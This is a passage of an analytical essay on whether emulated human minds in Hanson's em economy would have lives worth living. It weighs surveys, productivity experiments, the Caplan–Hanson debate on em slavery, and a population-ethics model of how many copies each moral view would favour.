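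That second step is essential, because the share of time skipped can't settle the matter alone. If someone would skip a fraction $s$ of the day, the day as a whole is bad only if the skipped hours are on average more than

$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

times as bad as the other hours are good. For 40%, this is 1.5. Most of what people want to skip is probably commuting, queuing and dull work, which is unlikely to be one and a half times as bad as dinner with friends is good. People may also skip time that is merely neutral, which makes the 40% look worse than it is.

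Ines would skip her 12 hours of work and keep her 4 hours of leisure, so her $s$ is 75% and her threshold is a third. Her work scores −1 an hour and her leisure 2.5, so the work is 0.4 times as bad as the leisure is good. That is mild by ordinary standards, but it exceeds her threshold, so her day as a whole scores below zero. Because ems work so much more than humans do, there is reason to worry about them even if their work is not nearly as unpleasant as the worst parts of a human day.

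The skipping question also avoids some of the trouble with asking people whether they are glad to exist, because fear of death and pride in a career don't affect whether someone would like to skip the next half-hour of a meeting. But its focus on short stretches of time means it can miss the value of a period as a whole. A parent might skip most of the hours spent with a screaming baby and still think, with some justification, that those years were the best of their life.

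### Trading a life in poverty for more years

Another way to compare a poor life with no life is to ask people whether they would accept poverty in order to live longer. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) did this in a survey experiment with about 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them some number of extra years, but buying it would keep their household below the national poverty line for the rest of their lives.

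Call the years left without the drug $D$ and the extra years $N$. Let $\theta$ be the share of a year's value that is lost by spending it in poverty, with being dead counted as zero. The drug is worth taking if $D + N$ poor years are better than $D$ years at the present standard of living, which is the case when

$$\theta < \frac{N}{D+N}.$$

Someone with 10 years left who refuses to live in poverty in exchange for 5 more years judges that poverty takes away at least a third of a year's value. Decerf and colleagues varied the two numbers at random, which let them estimate how $\theta$ is distributed across the population.

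When the drug was free, 8% of people had no interest in it, compared with 27% when it cost half their household's income and 53% when it meant poverty. With no discounting of the future, the median $\theta$ was 0.95 and the mean 0.71. The researchers suggest 0.75 as a reasonable middle value, which makes losing one year of life about as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. They also asked respondents whether most people in their country would choose to live to 75 entirely in poverty or to 50 without any poverty. Two-thirds thought most would choose the shorter life.

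If we apply these values to the humans in world H, whose lives are at 60, an equally long life spent entirely in poverty would be at 15 with a $\theta$ of 0.75, and at 3 with the median $\theta$ of 0.95. The ems in world E are between the two, at 5. At first sight, the general public regards a life in poverty much as the example describes em life, as worth living but not by much.

We can't learn from this study whether poor lives fall below zero, though, because Decerf and colleagues assume that they don't. They restrict $\theta$ to values between 0 and 1 because, they argue, governments can hardly base policy on the assumption that a poor person's death is an improvement. They recorded a value of 1 for respondents who said that life in poverty is not worth living and never accepted the drug on those terms. Some of those people may have thought a poor year was much worse than nothing, and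 allowing values above 1 would then have raised the mean.

There are stronger reasons to think that the study makes poverty look too bad. The poverty line it used was $16,800 per person per year in the United States and $950 in Nigeria. Yet the median $\theta$ was 0.95 for Americans in the survey's second wave and only 0.64 for Nigerians. Taken literally, the American answers imply that life is nearly worthless on an income most people in history would have considered a fortune. More likely, people were judging the fall from their present lives. Richer respondents were less willing to take the drug, which fits this explanation. The cost also fell on the whole household, so parents could refuse the drug to protect their children, however much they valued more years themselves. The effect on their family was among the most common reasons people gave for saying no to the half-income version.

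Respondents may also have underestimated how well they would adapt. Showing some of them photographs of poor households in their own country hardly changed their answers, so they weren't simply ignorant of what poverty looks like. But a photograph doesn't show what it is like to live in such a household after ten years there.

This suggests a distinction between ems that the human surveys on poverty don't make. An em copied from a comfortable human remembers her old life and goes through much the same fall into poverty that the survey describes, while an em copied from an em who has been poor for a century does neither. The survey may be a fair guide to how ems copied from comfortable humans will feel at the beginning, but a poor guide to how most ems feel.

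### Workaholics

Poor humans are short of material goods, but ems are mainly short of time, so Hanson also compares ems with workaholics. He suggests that the most productive ems would be like the hardest-working people we know, and asks whether such people's lives are worth at least half as much as typical ones. At one point he asks only whether they are within a factor of ten.

Some of his readers took this as an insult to workaholics, but he meant it as a lower limit and allowed that their lives might be worth more than average. Half of 60 is 30, six times the welfare assumed for ems in world E. Even a tenth would be 6, and with a thousand ems for each human, the ems would then add a hundred times as much welfare as the humans have. On the average view, world E would still be worse than H, because with the ems at 30 its average would be about 30, half that of H.

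The most relevant health study distinguishes working long hours from being a workaholic. Researchers surveyed 763 employees of an international financial consulting firm and, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, compared their answers with the company's health screenings. They were looking for signs of metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions including high blood pressure and high blood sugar that raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and diabetes. According to strategy+business' *Can Workaholism Be Good for You*, workaholics who disliked their jobs and felt unengaged had more complaints such as headaches, and were more likely to have high blood pressure and cholesterol. Those who felt dedicated to their work were generally in good health.

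Ems don't have biological bodies, so the physical results matter here only as a sign of strain. They suggest that long hours aren't enough to make people unwell, and that the effect depends on how people feel about the work. This supports Hanson's comparison for ems who love what they do, but counts against it for the others. The sample is also favourable, since consultants are well paid, chose their profession and can leave it, and those whom the hours made most miserable had probably left before the survey.

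Psychologists who study workaholism tend to see it as a compulsion. Research by Cecilie Schou Andreassen of the University of Bergen counts people as workaholics if they often or always meet at least four of seven criteria, which include working to reduce guilt, anxiety or depression, and becoming stressed when they can't work. Workaholics in her research had more of every kind of psychiatric symptom she measured, and 32.7% met the criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, compared with 12.7% of other people. She did not show that the work caused the symptoms. Some people may work constantly because they are anxious, and would be worse off without the work.

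One of Hanson's readers drew the same distinction without statistics. In this reader's view, workaholics who enjoy their work are having fun that other people pay for. Those who work to cope with something may still have lives worth living, but they would be better off cured. Another reader pointed out that many people work hard to get ahead of others, and wondered how that motive would survive in a world with a billion copies of oneself. An employer might then prefer somebody who enjoys work less but doesn't mind being nothing special.

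### From human lives to em lives

Ems would be free of the worst things about human poverty. They need not be hungry or ill, they don't see their children die, and a bad harvest can't kill them. If poor human lives are usually just worth living despite these hardships, lives without them should be clearly worth living. This is the best version of Hanson's argument, and a good reason not to assume that a low wage means a bad life.

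But ems may also lack things that poor people value. After morality and food, the people interviewed in Calcutta were most satisfied with their families and friends. Ems can have friends and spouses, but an economy that copies trained adults needs few children, so most ems would never raise one. Ems copied from parents would remember raising children and might long to do it again. Raising children often isn't pleasant from hour to hour, as answers to the skipping question would show, but for many people it is a large part of why a hard life was worth having.

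Ems' lives would also differ from human lives in variety. A peasant's year had planting, harvest, festivals and winter, and even a dedicated consultant stops after forty or fifty years. There is no human evidence about doing the same job, such as drafting contracts, for two centuries. Virtual worlds could make an em's evenings more varied than any human's, but they wouldn't add variety to her working hours or help spurs, which get no evenings off.

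The comparison with workaholics is weakest on leisure. A human who works 70 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for 45 years and lives to 80 spends about 151,000 hours working, or 32% of their waking life. Childhood, holidays and retirement take up much of the rest. Ines works 876,000 hours in 220 years, which is 68% of her waking life. Somebody who dislikes a 70-hour week can still have a good life because they spend two-thirds of their waking hours on other things, but Ines has only about a third of hers left for them.

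How work feels therefore matters more for her than for any human. If each hour of work scored 0.5 instead of −1, her life would total 3,520 instead of −80. Making every hour of her retirement twice as pleasant would add only 320.

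## How competition would shape the feelings of emulated workers

In a competitive market, employers want whichever ems do the most work for the money, and they don't have to make contract drafting pleasant for Ines. If cheerful lawyers draft better contracts than tense ones, employers will copy cheerful lawyers, and the −1 assumed for each of Ines's working hours is too low. If worry improves the drafting, that figure may be too high.

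### Hanson's case for cheerful workers

Hanson bases his predictions on which people would be worth copying. In a talk on his book, he says that the typical em would be as elite as a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist, and that we can predict its temperament from what we know about productive people today. The traits he expects include "married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful" and "non-neurotic". Psychologists use "neuroticism" to mean a tendency to anxiety, anger and low spirits, so ems with little of it should have fewer bad moods than most humans.

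With selection this extreme, even a modest link between happiness and productivity could make the selected workers much happier than average. *The Job Satisfaction–Job Performance Relationship* (Judge, Thoresen and colleagues, 2001) combined 312 samples of workers and estimated a correlation of about 0.3. If productivity follows a bell curve, the 500 most productive of 10 billion people would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, we would expect their job satisfaction to be about 0.3 × 5.5, or 1.65, standard deviations above average, which is higher than that of 95% of people.

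That figure depends on the correlation holding at the extreme, where nobody has measured it and where obsession may matter more than cheerfulness. Causation is also a problem, because success makes people satisfied with their jobs. A Nobel laureate may be happy partly because of the prize. An em copied from her would remember the prize, but would then spend decades among a billion others who remember it too. Hanson's argument is much stronger if good moods cause good work, which experiments can test.

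### Experiments on mood and output

The best-known experiments are by the economists Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*. They paid British students for each correct answer in a ten-minute test of adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. To cheer up some students, chosen at random, the researchers first showed them a comedy clip or, in another version, gave them free chocolate, fruit and drinks. These students got about 12% more done. They attempted more sums and were no less accurate. Students who had recently suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and did worse, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

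Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed about 1,800 sales workers at the call centres of the telecoms company BT for six months. They compared the workers' weekly reports of their mood with BT's sales records. Since good sales might cause good moods, the researchers isolated the effect of mood by using changes in the local weather, which affected how the workers felt but shouldn't have affected customers elsewhere in the country. They estimated that being happy raised sales by about 13%, mainly because happy workers turned more of their calls into sales, not because they worked longer hours.

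An advantage of 12 or 13% would be decisive in an em economy, where wages are close to costs and employers can copy the better worker without limit. But sounding cheerful is part of the work of selling over the telephone, and other moods may suit other tasks. Forgas, Goldenberg and Unkelbach (2009), in *Can Bad Weather Improve Your Memory?*, found that shoppers in Sydney remembered more of the objects on a shop counter on gloomy days, when their mood was worse. The study was small, but checking a contract for errors may be more like remembering objects than like selling broadband.

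More importantly, these experiments measure the effect of becoming somewhat happier than before, not whether the most productive mood is above zero. If Ines's work went from −1 an hour to −0.5 and her output rose by 12%, her employer would be pleased, but she would still dislike every hour of it. Nor has anyone tested whether the gain would last through a thousand comedy clips.

### Bostrom on the mood that pays best

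In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage reprinted from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining how we would feel in an em's place. He thinks it slightly more relevant that people in worldwide surveys average 3.1 on a happiness scale from 1 to 4 and report good feelings more often than bad ones. But he gives even this little weight, because the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery would make it easy to adjust how good or bad an em feels. An em's virtual palaces and beaches, or its long hours, would then tell us little about how it felt. Owners looking for the best return would choose their ems' moods, so how ems felt would depend on which moods were most productive in which jobs.

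Bostrom argues that what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help edited minds in virtual offices. He is answering the argument that a fairly happy mood has served human minds well in most times and places, and so will probably serve minds like ours in future. For example, he suggests that cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it signalled good health and standing, which made people popular. Human brains would then be happier than they need to be to get things done, and an employer who had no use for the signal could remove the excess happiness.

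He also suggests that happy minds might waste effort on "flights of fancy", and that a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes might be best for most work. In his worst case, an em feels as if it were running at full speed on a steep treadmill, with no break until its death in 49 years. In his best case, the most productive state is "joyful eagerness", and the em economy is close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which case is right.

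Bostrom's caution seems justified, but the signalling argument gives less reason for pessimism than it appears to. Ems work in teams, marry and have customers, and Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together and to socialise mainly with each other. A sullen colleague harms everyone in such a team. The argument is stronger for spurs that work alone on a file and meet nobody.

The experiments are slight evidence that emulated workers would be eager, at least if they were much like us, but they have little bearing on minds that engineers have changed a great deal. Bostrom concludes that it would be valuable to make it possible to intervene if em life turned out badly, and to give ems a way to stop existing if their lives stayed worse than nothing.

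### Workers who cannot quit

In his book, Hanson notes that physical punishment is rare in advanced industrial jobs and infers that pain isn't much use as a motivator there. Caplan replies on Econlib that employers don't hurt free workers because the workers would leave. Where people couldn't leave, as in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany, their masters used pain freely. This is a good reply, since punishment could be rare either because it doesn't work or because workers can leave, and we can't tell which by looking at today's jobs.

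In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson answers that slaves in the Soviet and Nazi camps were not known for high output, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. Employers who want workers to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others mostly look for other ways to motivate them. He asks who would expect torture to make the few hundred most productive people in the world more productive in the long run. Caplan replies, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He thinks the camps produced little because their purpose was to crush enemies, and that the research on motivation covers only workers who can resign. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly because they feared execution if they failed.

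Caplan's Soviet example is weaker than he thinks. The Soviet scientists used information stolen from the American bomb project, and those who succeeded were given large rewards as well as being spared. The Americans had already built a bomb in about three years with scientists who were free to resign, and at least one did. So it is hard to tell whether fear added anything. At most, the Soviet case shows that frightened people can do very demanding work, which is enough to refute the claim that threats and skilled work never go together.

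Caplan also has an economic argument for why ems would be easier to threaten than humans. A slave owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do has to guess a quota. If he threatens to kill everyone who works below the level of the top tenth, he has to kill 90% of them. An owner who has tested a few copies of Ines can set a quota that the other copies will barely meet.

If that is right, the owner would rarely have to carry out the threat, and the harm would come mostly from fear. That harm could still be very large. If dread made each hour of Ines's work one point worse, her working day would fall from −2 to −14. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that an owner could raise a single em under severe punishment, copy it, and only pretend to be ready to punish the copies. With a million copies, the cost of the punishment per copy would be close to nothing, but every copy would remember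 it.

Threats can make work worse by making workers afraid to disagree. A commenter on another of Caplan's posts, on Econlib (2016), overlooked this in arguing that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers because an owner can use every incentive an ordinary employer has, and more. Another commenter had employed a man on work release from prison, who could not safely disagree with him because a complaint could send the man back to a cell. The man did better work later, when he was free. This is only one case, but a lawyer would also serve her client poorly if she were afraid to say that a contract was badly drafted.

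Caplan seems surest that owners would copy docile people, a part of his forecast that involves little pain. His reason is that owners then "don't have to use resources to torture and scare them". A world of docile ems would have much less need for terror, so the two halves of his objection partly cancel out. One of his readers went further and asked why owners wouldn't simply copy people who enjoy serving others.

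Docile workers wouldn't necessarily be happy. Hanson found that psychologists treat docility as a form of passivity, along with submissiveness and dependence. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism and less strongly with agreeableness. Since neurotic people are less productive, Hanson doubts that docile workers would win in the market. But if Caplan is right that owners would select for docility anyway, the link with neuroticism suggests their workers would be anxious.

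### Whether poor workers are worth enslaving

Hanson's other replies concern whether anyone would bother to own ems. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he reviews research on the economics of slavery and distinguishes several kinds of control. Under full control, owners dictated what slaves did and enforced it with pain, as on galleys or in mines. Owners more often gave skilled and domestic slaves some discretion and let them keep part of their earnings. Other owners demanded only a fixed payment or a share of income and left slaves to find their own work and lodgings, an arrangement close to being in debt.

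He concedes that threats of pain plausibly raised output on the cotton plantations of the American South, and he expects full control to be profitable in some parts of the em economy. But most em jobs are complex, and he thinks owners would do no better than lenders in those jobs, because slavery damages motivation. If an em has to repay a loan for its hardware, its creditor already gets most of what an owner could.

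Hanson's history is not entirely reliable. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. He singled out the claim that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In the 1860 census, almost 4 million of the roughly 12 million people in the slave states were slaves, about a third. As Econlib recounts, the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer concluded in 1958 that slavery in the South was profitable for the average owner, and a long debate in the technical journals confirmed this. So we can't count on slavery dying out because it is inefficient.

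Hanson's strongest reply is about wages. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he borrows the economist Paul Krugman's argument that it is pointless to enslave a man unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. Serfdom had withered in crowded Europe by 1300, but it grew in Russia in the sixteenth century, when new land on the steppe made workers scarce and would otherwise have raised their pay. If an em costs $10 a year to run and a free em earns $100, Hanson says, many people will be tempted to run stolen copies on hidden computers and torture them into working. If free ems earn little more than $10, there is little to gain. He therefore thinks a minimum wage for ems could be dangerous.

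This argument depends on how close wages are to costs. Suppose Ines costs $1 an hour to run, day and night, and works 12 hours a day.

| Ines's wage per hour | Her hours of work | Earnings per day | Running cost per day | What an owner could keep | Her day's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 12 | $48 | $24 | $24 | −2 |
| $2 | 12 | $24 | $24 | nothing | −2 |
| $2 | 16 | $32 | $24 | $8 | −16 |

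At a wage of four dollars, the top of the range Hanson forecasts, the owner of an emulated worker could double his money. At two dollars, he would earn no profit unless he also used her four hours of leisure for work, which would make her day eight times as bad. He could also delete her on the last day of her career. This would save about 9% of the cost of running her for her whole life, but would leave her life with a value of −400 instead of −80.

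Hanson could plausibly answer that ems have leisure because they work badly without it, so an owner would gain nothing by taking it away. But if so, low wages protect ems from slavery only because free ems have already given up everything that an owner could profitably take. Free and enslaved ems would work the same hours and differ only in fear, dignity and the freedom to leave.

Those differences matter, so Hanson is still right that poverty is not slavery. When a reader of *Superintelligence 18* asked what the difference was, since poor people also have to do work they hate for others, Hanson answered that most poor people in history were not anyone's employees. His answer is less comforting for ems, because most of them would be employees.

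Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* also argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people copied must either have expected decent treatment or have been killed against their will. Volunteers at the top of their careers would not sign up for slavery. Yet Hanson admits in his review that this gives limited protection, since one productive em in the wrong hands could supply copies for a whole slave sector if the law allowed it. Whether the law would allow it depends partly on how much sympathy humans have for ems. Caplan expects humans to care less about ems than about animals, and roughly as much as they care about characters in video games. His evidence comes largely from science fiction, and a reader pointed out that in some stories people feel terrible about hurting a robot.

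### Whether a full market leaves everyone frustrated

Even free ems with kind employers might be unhappy if competition gave them desires that few could satisfy. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that we should expect this. Selection will favour ems whose motives lead them to make as many copies as possible, though they may not think of it that way and may simply crave hardware, energy or money. But the number of ems has to stop growing when it reaches what resources can support. From then on, most attempts to get more must fail, so ems will spend most of their time not getting what they most want.

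Another commenter replied with an analogy to pigs. Farmers keep raising pigs until one more pig would cost as much as it is worth, so the market for pigs is full. A full market limits how many pigs there are, but it doesn't mean they are frustrated. They could all be content, and if someone bred a happier pig, farmers could replace the old ones with it at no loss.

The first commenter answered that pigs don't choose how many pigs there will be. Farmers breed them for meat, which creates no pressure towards any particular state of mind. Ems help determine their own numbers by accepting or refusing copies and by competing for the work that pays for them, so selection acts directly on what they want.

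This answer shows that the case of the pigs doesn't settle the matter, but the original argument still has a gap. Selection favours ems who do what leads to more copies, and many different motives could lead them to do it. Humans, for example, evolved under selection for having descendants, but they want sex, food and the company of their children, and they can satisfy most of these desires without having as many children as possible. An em who is absorbed in each contract, and who agrees whenever somebody offers to pay for a copy, may leave as many copies as one who thinks about copies all day. The absorbed em can also regularly get what she wants in a stable population.

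The argument is stronger where ambition wins work. If an em who is never satisfied looks harder for clients and takes more risks, she could drive contented rivals out of business, and her dissatisfaction would spread as she was copied. That may well describe founders and managers. The argument is less convincing for the spurs that do most of the work, because they leave no copies and what they want matters only through the team or clan that sent them. The first commenter acknowledged that selection might act on groups of ems rather than individuals, but had not worked out what would follow.

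The market also takes time to fill. Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, and at a thousand times human speed a month lasts an em more than 80 years. If the number of ems grows as fast, it will double more than twice during a 200-year career, to about five times its starting size. An em who wants a few successors therefore has a good chance of getting them, and the frustration argument applies mainly after this period of growth.

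### What changes if minds can be edited

So far, these arguments have mostly treated an em as a copy of somebody. In his talk, Hanson assumes that ems are black boxes. Their owners can switch them on or off, copy or erase them, and run them fast or slow, but don't understand them well enough to change how they work inside. His book also allows some limited tweaks.

If that is nearly right, Hanson's argument from productive humans is at its strongest, because the only moods available are those of the people who were scanned. Employers would still have more control over ems than over humans, because they could choose when to copy them. They could save Ines on the best morning of her year and start every spur from that file, so that each began its hour of work rested and in good spirits. The threats Caplan describes are also most relevant here, because an owner who can't edit a reluctant em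 has to persuade it, frighten it or replace it with a copy of someone else.

Many of Hanson's readers think the black-box period would be short. One of them, commenting on the same post as the pig-breeding critic, compared editing an em to brain surgery in which the surgeon can undo every cut and has a perfect copy of the patient to check against. This reader expected engineers to need only weeks to produce minds with any motives they chose. The ems would feel as though they had taken a pill and suddenly found "great joy in designing weapons or whatever". The reader saw no reason to make a toiling em who didn't love to toil, and thought it might even be immoral.

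With this kind of editing, it matters little that the scanned humans were happy, because an engineer could make their ems more or less happy. Owners would have little use for pain, because they could make ems willing to work. They could also remove the cravings behind the frustration argument, but competition would bring them back if edited ems with stronger cravings did better. Bostrom's question about which mood is most profitable would still be open.

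Competition may not favor any particular level of happiness. To do her job, Ines needs to feel better when a clause is right than when it is wrong, and that difference could be all the motivation she needs. Good drafting might feel like 1 and bad drafting like −1, or they might feel like 4 and 2. Another of Hanson's readers hoped for something like this, with specially designed rewards replacing most punishments. If only the difference matters, ems could have wonderful working lives without making anyone worse off. Their employers would only have to care slightly about this, or a law would have to require it.

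Nobody knows whether minds can work like that. Humans tend to get used to good fortune, and an em at a steady 4 might lose interest in doing better. Peter McCluskey, who argued with Caplan about how closely owners could supervise ems, is fairly optimistic. He writes on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that minds could be designed to enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He suspects that people dislike work mainly because evolution shaped them to care about the near future, while the rewards of a modern career take years to arrive. He would gladly alter his own mind to be more comfortable with long projects.

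He worries more that the ability to enjoy things might take up a little storage or computing time, giving minds without it a slight advantage that would add up over many rounds of copying. Suppose joyless ems start as one in a thousand and gain 0.1% on the others in every round. They would need about 6,900 rounds to become half the population. With an advantage of 12%, the size of the effect in the comedy-clip experiments, it would take about 61. So if enjoyment really helps people work, happy ems could take over quickly. If it is a slight burden, there would be a long time to respond. McCluskey thinks global agreements are fairly feasible when obeying them requires little sacrifice, though he admits that checking everybody's software would be hard.

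Extensive editing could also remove feelings. Bostrom suggests that a very different kind of mind might work best with an explicit list of goals and nothing like pleasure or pain. Such workers would have no welfare on a hedonistic view.

### An expert forecast for digital minds

No survey seems to have asked experts how happy ems would be, but one asked about conscious computers in general. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts in February and March 2025 from 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They asked whether the collective welfare of all the digital minds that would exist ten years after the first one would be positive or negative on balance, counting only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

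Fifty-two people rated the balance of feeling they expected for digital minds on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, so the typical respondent was mildly hopeful. But 20%, or about ten people, expected a negative balance, meaning that the digital minds would be worse off than if they felt nothing. The mean was 4.4, and the standard deviation of 1.5 was much larger than the mean's distance of 0.4 from neutral.

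The optimists expected developers to design systems to be happy. They also thought that happier systems might be more productive or easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. The pessimists mentioned abuse by people who don't believe the systems can feel, a lack of legal protection, monotonous work, and design that aims at usefulness and ignores welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, and they put more weight on respondents' reasons than on the numbers.

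The numbers are even weaker evidence about ems, because the question told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they weren't forecasting how such simulations would feel. Some of their reasons don't apply to ems. One was that training could tie success at a task to pleasant experience, so that a system would enjoy its work by default. Another was that training might itself involve a great deal of suffering. An em starts with a human's likes and dislikes, so if Ines found contracts tedious before the scan, she will find them tedious afterwards unless somebody changes her.

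## What each standard says about how many copies to make

The number of ems can affect their welfare. Every copy of Ines needs hardware, energy and cooling, and if these are scarce, each extra copy leaves less for the others. World E left out this effect by fixing the number of ems at 10 trillion and their welfare at 5. A small model that includes it shows how many copies would be best under each standard, and how that compares with the number a free market would produce.

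### Sharing a fixed income

Suppose $n$ ems share a fixed income $R$ equally, so that each gets $c = R/n$. Let $z$ be the income at which an em's life is neutral, and let each em's welfare be the natural logarithm

$$w = \ln\frac{c}{z}.$$

Welfare is then zero at an income of $z$, and every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers found roughly this pattern in human life satisfaction. (These units are not the ones that put humans at 60 and ems at 5.)

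Average welfare falls with every extra em, so the average view wants as few ems as possible. The total is $n\ln(R/nz)$, which is highest when

$$c = ez \approx 2.72z.$$

One more em lowers everyone's income by a fraction of about $1/n$. Each of the $n$ others then loses about $1/n$ of a unit of welfare, or one unit in total, so a new em raises total welfare only if its own welfare is above 1. With a critical level of $k$, its welfare has to be above $1 + k$, and the best income is $ze^{1+k}$. An averagist who also counts a huge background population gets nearly the same answer, with that population's average welfare in place of $k$.

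Under free copying, these standards don't determine how many copies are made, because copying continues until each em's income falls to the subsistence cost, $s$. The table is based on the assumptions that the ems share a total income of $10 trillion a day and that a life on $1 a day is neutral.

| What sets the number | Income per em per day | Number of ems | Welfare per em | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
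| Average view | $10 trillion | 1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Critical level of 1 | $7.39 | 1.35 trillion | 2 | 2.71 trillion |
| Total view | $2.72 | 3.68 trillion | 1 | 3.68 trillion |
| Free copying, subsistence at $1.50 | $1.50 | 6.67 trillion | 0.41 | 2.70 trillion |
| Free copying, subsistence at $1.05 | $1.05 | 9.52 trillion | 0.05 | 0.46 trillion |
| Free copying, subsistence at $0.80 | $0.80 | 12.5 trillion | −0.22 | −2.79 trillion |

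When subsistence costs $1.50, every em has a life worth living, but a totalist would still prefer 45% fewer of them. A totalist would also prefer fewer ems at any other $s$ between $z$ and $2.72z$, and so can't defend free copying just by showing that ems' lives are worth living. Hanson's criterion, which counts lives worth living, does support free copying, and it ranks the population at $1.05 highest of these six. If subsistence cost more than $2.72, copying would stop before reaching the number preferred by a totalist, who would then have no objection to the market.

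A population of 3.68 trillion ems ranks highest under the total view, but its value is zero under a critical-level view with the level set at 1, because each em's life is exactly at that level.

In this model, the dispute over whether em lives fall below zero is about whether $s$ is below $z$. The survey by Decerf, Sterck and Hoy gives a very rough idea of where $z$ might be for humans. If a year spent in poverty loses three-quarters of its value, as they suggested, the poverty line is about 1.6 times $z$. If it loses 95%, the median answer, the line is about 1.08 times $z$. Both estimates assume that welfare is logarithmic and that the person would otherwise earn four times the poverty line. At either level, life is worth living, but a totalist would want fewer people sharing a fixed income. However, the study assumed that poor lives are above zero, so the poverty line could still be below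 $z$.

### What changes when ems produce

The model's biggest fault is that its ems only consume. Real ems would work, so a new copy would add to the income that the others share. Suppose income grows with the number of ems as

$$R = An^{a},$$

where $A$ is a constant and $a$ says how quickly extra workers stop being useful. The total view then wants an income per em of

$$c = ze^{1-a}.$$

If $a$ is 0, this is the original 2.72 times $z$. It falls to 1.65 times $z$ if $a$ is 0.5, and to 1.11 times $z$ if $a$ is 0.9. When $a$ is 1, a new em takes nothing from the others on balance, so on the total view, adding any em whose life is above zero is an improvement. The range in which lives are good but there are too many of them therefore narrows as copies become more productive, and it can vanish.

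Hanson noted in 1994 that knowledge seems to grow faster when there are more people to produce it. If that effect were strong enough to push $a$ above 1, each new em would make the others richer, and even an averagist would want more copies. The case of a lone em in the table's top row is absurd for the same reason, since one em couldn't produce $10 trillion a day. But $a$ should fall once ems have used up the cheap energy and the best sites for cooling. The objection that there are too many ems therefore gets stronger as the em economy goes from growing quickly to running into physical limits.

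The ems also wouldn't keep everything they produce. When extra copies push wages down, part of what the existing workers lose goes to the owners of the land and hardware. If they are already rich, a logarithmic measure gives their gain little weight.

Finally, the model treats $z$, the income at which life is neutral, as fixed, but engineers might be able to change it. At the total view's preferred number, total welfare is $R/ez$, so halving $z$ would double the total, while letting copying continue until incomes fall to $1.50 loses only 27% of it. Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways in which digital minds might get more well-being than humans do from the same resources. For example, they could be free of the boredom that makes pleasures fade, or have wants that take almost no resources to satisfy. If even a few of these are feasible, a totalist should worry more about which minds people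 copy than about how many copies they make.

### Whether anyone could limit copying

In a free market, copying would not stop at $2.72 unless somebody imposed a limit. Whoever makes a copy gets a worker, a fee or a successor, while trillions of others each lose a tiny fraction of their income.

Hanson raised doubts about the coordination and surveillance this would take as early as 1994. In an essay that year, he argued that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay matters until some country went ahead. Even a world government might miss copying that people hid with encryption. Because computers would keep getting cheaper, he thought delay would also make the eventual change more abrupt and give the first few people scanned a bigger advantage over everyone else.

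He also distrusts the power needed to enforce a limit. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about the risks of advanced AI, he said he was wary of the global control needed to stop anyone from creating descendants without officially approved values. He was writing about control over values, but a cap on the number of copies would require inspecting the same data centres.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* reaches a similar view of what a limit would take. It names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. Someone who gives each of these even odds, supposing the ones before it have failed, should put the chance that all three are missing at one in eight. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, its chance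 of winning is at least that high.

Assadi's historical example, the spread of farming, closely resembles the model's result. Farmers got more food from the same land, so their societies grew larger and took territory from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome, but it didn't depend on anyone choosing it. Assadi also gives reasons why the future may be different. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents. Advanced AI systems could enforce a rule for a very long time, and people could reset them if their goals drifted. AI is so far ahead of brain emulation that such systems might well exist before the first em does. Given Hanson's worry about control, it is less clear whether anyone should want them.

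Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied to Hanson's posts on this subject with a list of six ways to avoid subsistence incomes, *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. Dai had humans in mind, and some of the six work badly for ems:

- A world government controls population everywhere.
- Strong defences let each country limit its own numbers and keep others out. One reply, apparently Hanson's, was that this would raise incomes in the countries with limits but might not raise the world's median. It would do so if something else persuaded most countries to adopt limits.
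- Countries that spend too much on people and too little on machines lose power to their rivals. This is doubtful for ems, who are machines that pay their own way, though it could hold if ordinary software were more useful to an army than another billion ems.
- Growth never ends. But if factories can turn new wealth into new ems as fast as it arrives, growth raises their number and not their incomes. One commenter suggested sending the surplus population to newly created universes, and someone answered that incomes there could be at subsistence too.
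- Ideas spread that lead people to put their resources into promoting the ideas instead of having children. An em who spent her wages on a cause might do this, but ems who spent theirs on copies would soon outnumber her.
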